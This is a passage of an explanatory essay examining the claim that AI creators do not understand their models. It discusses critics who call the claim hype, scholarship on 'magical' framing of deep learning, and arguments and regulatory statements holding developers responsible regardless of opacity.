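Some critics accepted that the letter was not about secrecy but thought it helped the companies anyway. In AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called the letter "criti-hype", meaning criticism that exaggerates the power of what it attacks. In their view, it flattered companies by portraying them as "creators of otherworldly tools". Bender similarly told McCarty Carino that talk of world-ending AI was "a sales technique".

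Narayanan and Kapoor also feared that the letter would lead companies to lock down their models even more. Fear of machine-made propaganda, for instance, gives a company a good reason to keep a model closed. Outside researchers would then find it harder to work on real weaknesses, such as chatbots that leak confidential details. The letter cannot have caused OpenAI's silence about GPT-4, which began two weeks before the letter came out. Some companies did disclose less in later years, but commercial competition explains that at least as well as the letter does.

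Neither charge was about the sentence on creators. Narayanan and Kapoor objected to the claim that AI was becoming "human-competitive" and to the letter's more speculative dangers. Extending the charge of hype to "not even their creators can understand" assumes that ignorance makes a product attractive, which it does not do on its own. Few people would buy a lift if its manufacturer said nobody knew why it stopped at the right floor. Salvaggio similarly writes that, unless people are in awe of a technology, lack of control simply makes it "a shoddy system". The admission becomes flattering when someone combines it with a claim of great power, as the letter did.

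In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute addressed whether the letter fuelled hype. It defended its view of what AI could do and what might come next, but allowed that "perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this". The institute did not mention understanding of the models in this answer.

In his essay, Salvaggio accuses the industry of making myths about the black box, but he also says that Dario Amodei was "speaking accurately" when he wrote that Anthropic does not understand how its own creations work. Amodei's statement can be true even if it benefits his company. Its accuracy depends on what researchers can explain, and studies of actual networks are better evidence of that than anyone's motives.

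A convenient claim deserves extra checking, preferably against the views of people with nothing to sell. In *Enchanted Determinism*, Campolo and Crawford (2020) severely criticize the habit of describing deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, as magic. But they say the habit is "not reducible to marketing hype or journalistic license", because experts, critics and the public all share it. Their examples include Stuart Russell, who in 2018 called the success of deep learning "still a kind of magic", and Ali Rahimi, a Google researcher who compared the field to alchemy. Rahimi was complaining that people did not know why some models worked, so his comparison is unlikely to have been marketing.

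### From "no one understands" to "no one is responsible"

People who read the claim as a complaint about secrecy assume that anything unknown about a system is being withheld. The opposite mistake is to conclude that, if nobody understands a system, a company has nothing useful to disclose and nobody is to blame for what the system does.

Pasquale, a law professor at the University of Maryland, criticised this reasoning in 2016, six years before ChatGPT was released. He called it the "sweet mystery of machine learning" approach to avoiding regulation. Anyone can read a list of the data sources used in a credit-scoring system, however complex the system is. Pasquale wants to know what data the lender fed into it, and he does not want health records to be included.

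He also noticed that defenders of such systems could argue both that the data are a trade secret and that the processing is too complex for a human to understand. A company that makes both arguments withholds the data, which people could understand, and uses the complexity of the processing to discourage questions.

One of Pasquale's examples is the lending company Affirm. Asked why the firm had made a particular loan, its chief executive said, "I wouldn't know," and explained that the mathematical model had approved the borrower. The firm's lawyer added that it wanted to avoid a tool that seems neutral but whose effects are not. As the lawyer's remark suggests, a company can still answer for its model's effects. If a lender approves 60 percent of applicants from one group and 40 percent from another with similar finances, a regulator can demand a justification for the gap without knowing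 anything about how the model works.

Campolo and Crawford describe how talk of inexplicable machines protects the people who make them by inviting the excuse "how could we have known?" They discuss a study in which two researchers, Wang and Kosinski, used a neural network to guess people's sexual orientation from photographs. The researchers recognised only two genders and two orientations, and paid workers to remove everyone who was not white from the dataset. They also chose to do the study despite the danger to people in countries where homosexuality is illegal. Anyone can question these decisions, even if little is known about what the network detected in the faces.

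A company that says it does not fully understand its product knows that the product may surprise it, which is a reason to test more and release more slowly. Ignorance sometimes reduces blame, as when a driver's brakes fail without warning, but this company is more like a driver who has seen a warning light. Mitchell objects to people who say that they "cannot predict" how AI will behave and so must release it to find out. She argues that developers could foresee a good deal by writing down who will use a system, whom else it will affect, and what happens when people use it in unintended ways. They could also look at the training data. If it contains instructions for making bombs, nobody should be surprised that the model can supply some.

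A manufacturer can generally be liable for harm caused by a product it does not understand. Under strict product liability, it may have to pay for damage from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. Instead of a pause, Narayanan and Kapoor recommended product safety and consumer protection as the model for regulating AI applications.

American regulators drew the same distinction within a month of the letter, when four federal agencies issued a joint statement in April 2023 on discrimination by automated systems. According to Mondaq's *Federal regulators remain focused on AI-based discrimination*, the agencies noted that the workings of many such systems are unclear to most people and, in some cases, to "even the developer of the tool". That wording is very close to "not even their creators", but the agencies did not treat a developer's lack of understanding as a defence. Lina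 Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said in a press release from the US consumer finance regulator (CFPB, 2023) that the law makes no exemption for AI, and promised to use the agencies' full legal powers.

In its letter, the Future of Life Institute also called for "liability for AI-caused harm", and in its FAQ it mentioned its support for a European directive on liability. Bender, one of the letter's harshest critics, agreed that there should be liability. She objected mainly to the wording, because "AI-caused harm" leaves out the people who decide to put a system into use. She wanted liability to rest clearly with people and corporations.

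### How common the two mistakes were

Computing is the only outlet known to have misreported Bender's remark as a claim that disclosure would allow people to understand the models. Nobody seems to have surveyed the coverage systematically, so there is no good evidence that this misreading was common.

There is somewhat more evidence that writers before the letter confused secrecy with a lack of understanding in a looser way. In December 2022, the headline of The Conversation's *Everyone's having a field day with ChatGPT* continued "nobody knows how it actually works". The article is about OpenAI's failure to publish its methods. It complains that the public had only a short blog post, whereas Google had published the methods and code for its earlier language model BERT. OpenAI knew its own methods, so "nobody" was wrong in the article's sense, although it would have been defensible as a statement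 about the model's mechanisms. Some months earlier, WHYY's *As AI language skills grow, so do scientists' concerns* had described the team behind BLOOM, a large open model, as aiming to "open up the black box". Releasing BLOOM let researchers inspect the model but did not explain how it worked.

*ChatGPT lies about scientific results, needs open source alternatives, say researchers*, a February 2023 news report, covered a comment in Nature by researchers who worried that companies "might conceal the inner workings" of their chatbots and wanted open alternatives. The reporter pointed out that the comment did not address whether an open model would solve the black-box problem.

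Some people rejected the claim about creators without appealing to secrecy. The AI researcher Arlie Coles wrote in July 2023 that "we do know what we're building and how it works", as quoted in Mind Matters' *Do AI Developers Really Not Know What They're Making?* (2023). Coles described neural networks as "number-mappers" that the public could learn to understand. This is a version of the objection that language models are all known arithmetic, and whether it is right does not depend on how much companies publish.

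Scholars have paid far more attention to the inference that makers who do not understand a model are not responsible for it. *Any Sufficiently Transparent Magic* (2024) argues that hype lets the makers of AI claim to have built something very powerful over which they have "no responsibility or control". Thomasen and Kellen (2025), in *Smoke & Mirrors*, describe magical language as a way to avoid legal or moral responsibility. But these works mostly identify a tendency in how people talk, and it is much harder to find a company stating outright that it is not responsible because nobody understands its model. Pichai came fairly close when he answered Pelley's question about releasing Bard with a remark about the human mind, but he did not deny that the decision was Google's.
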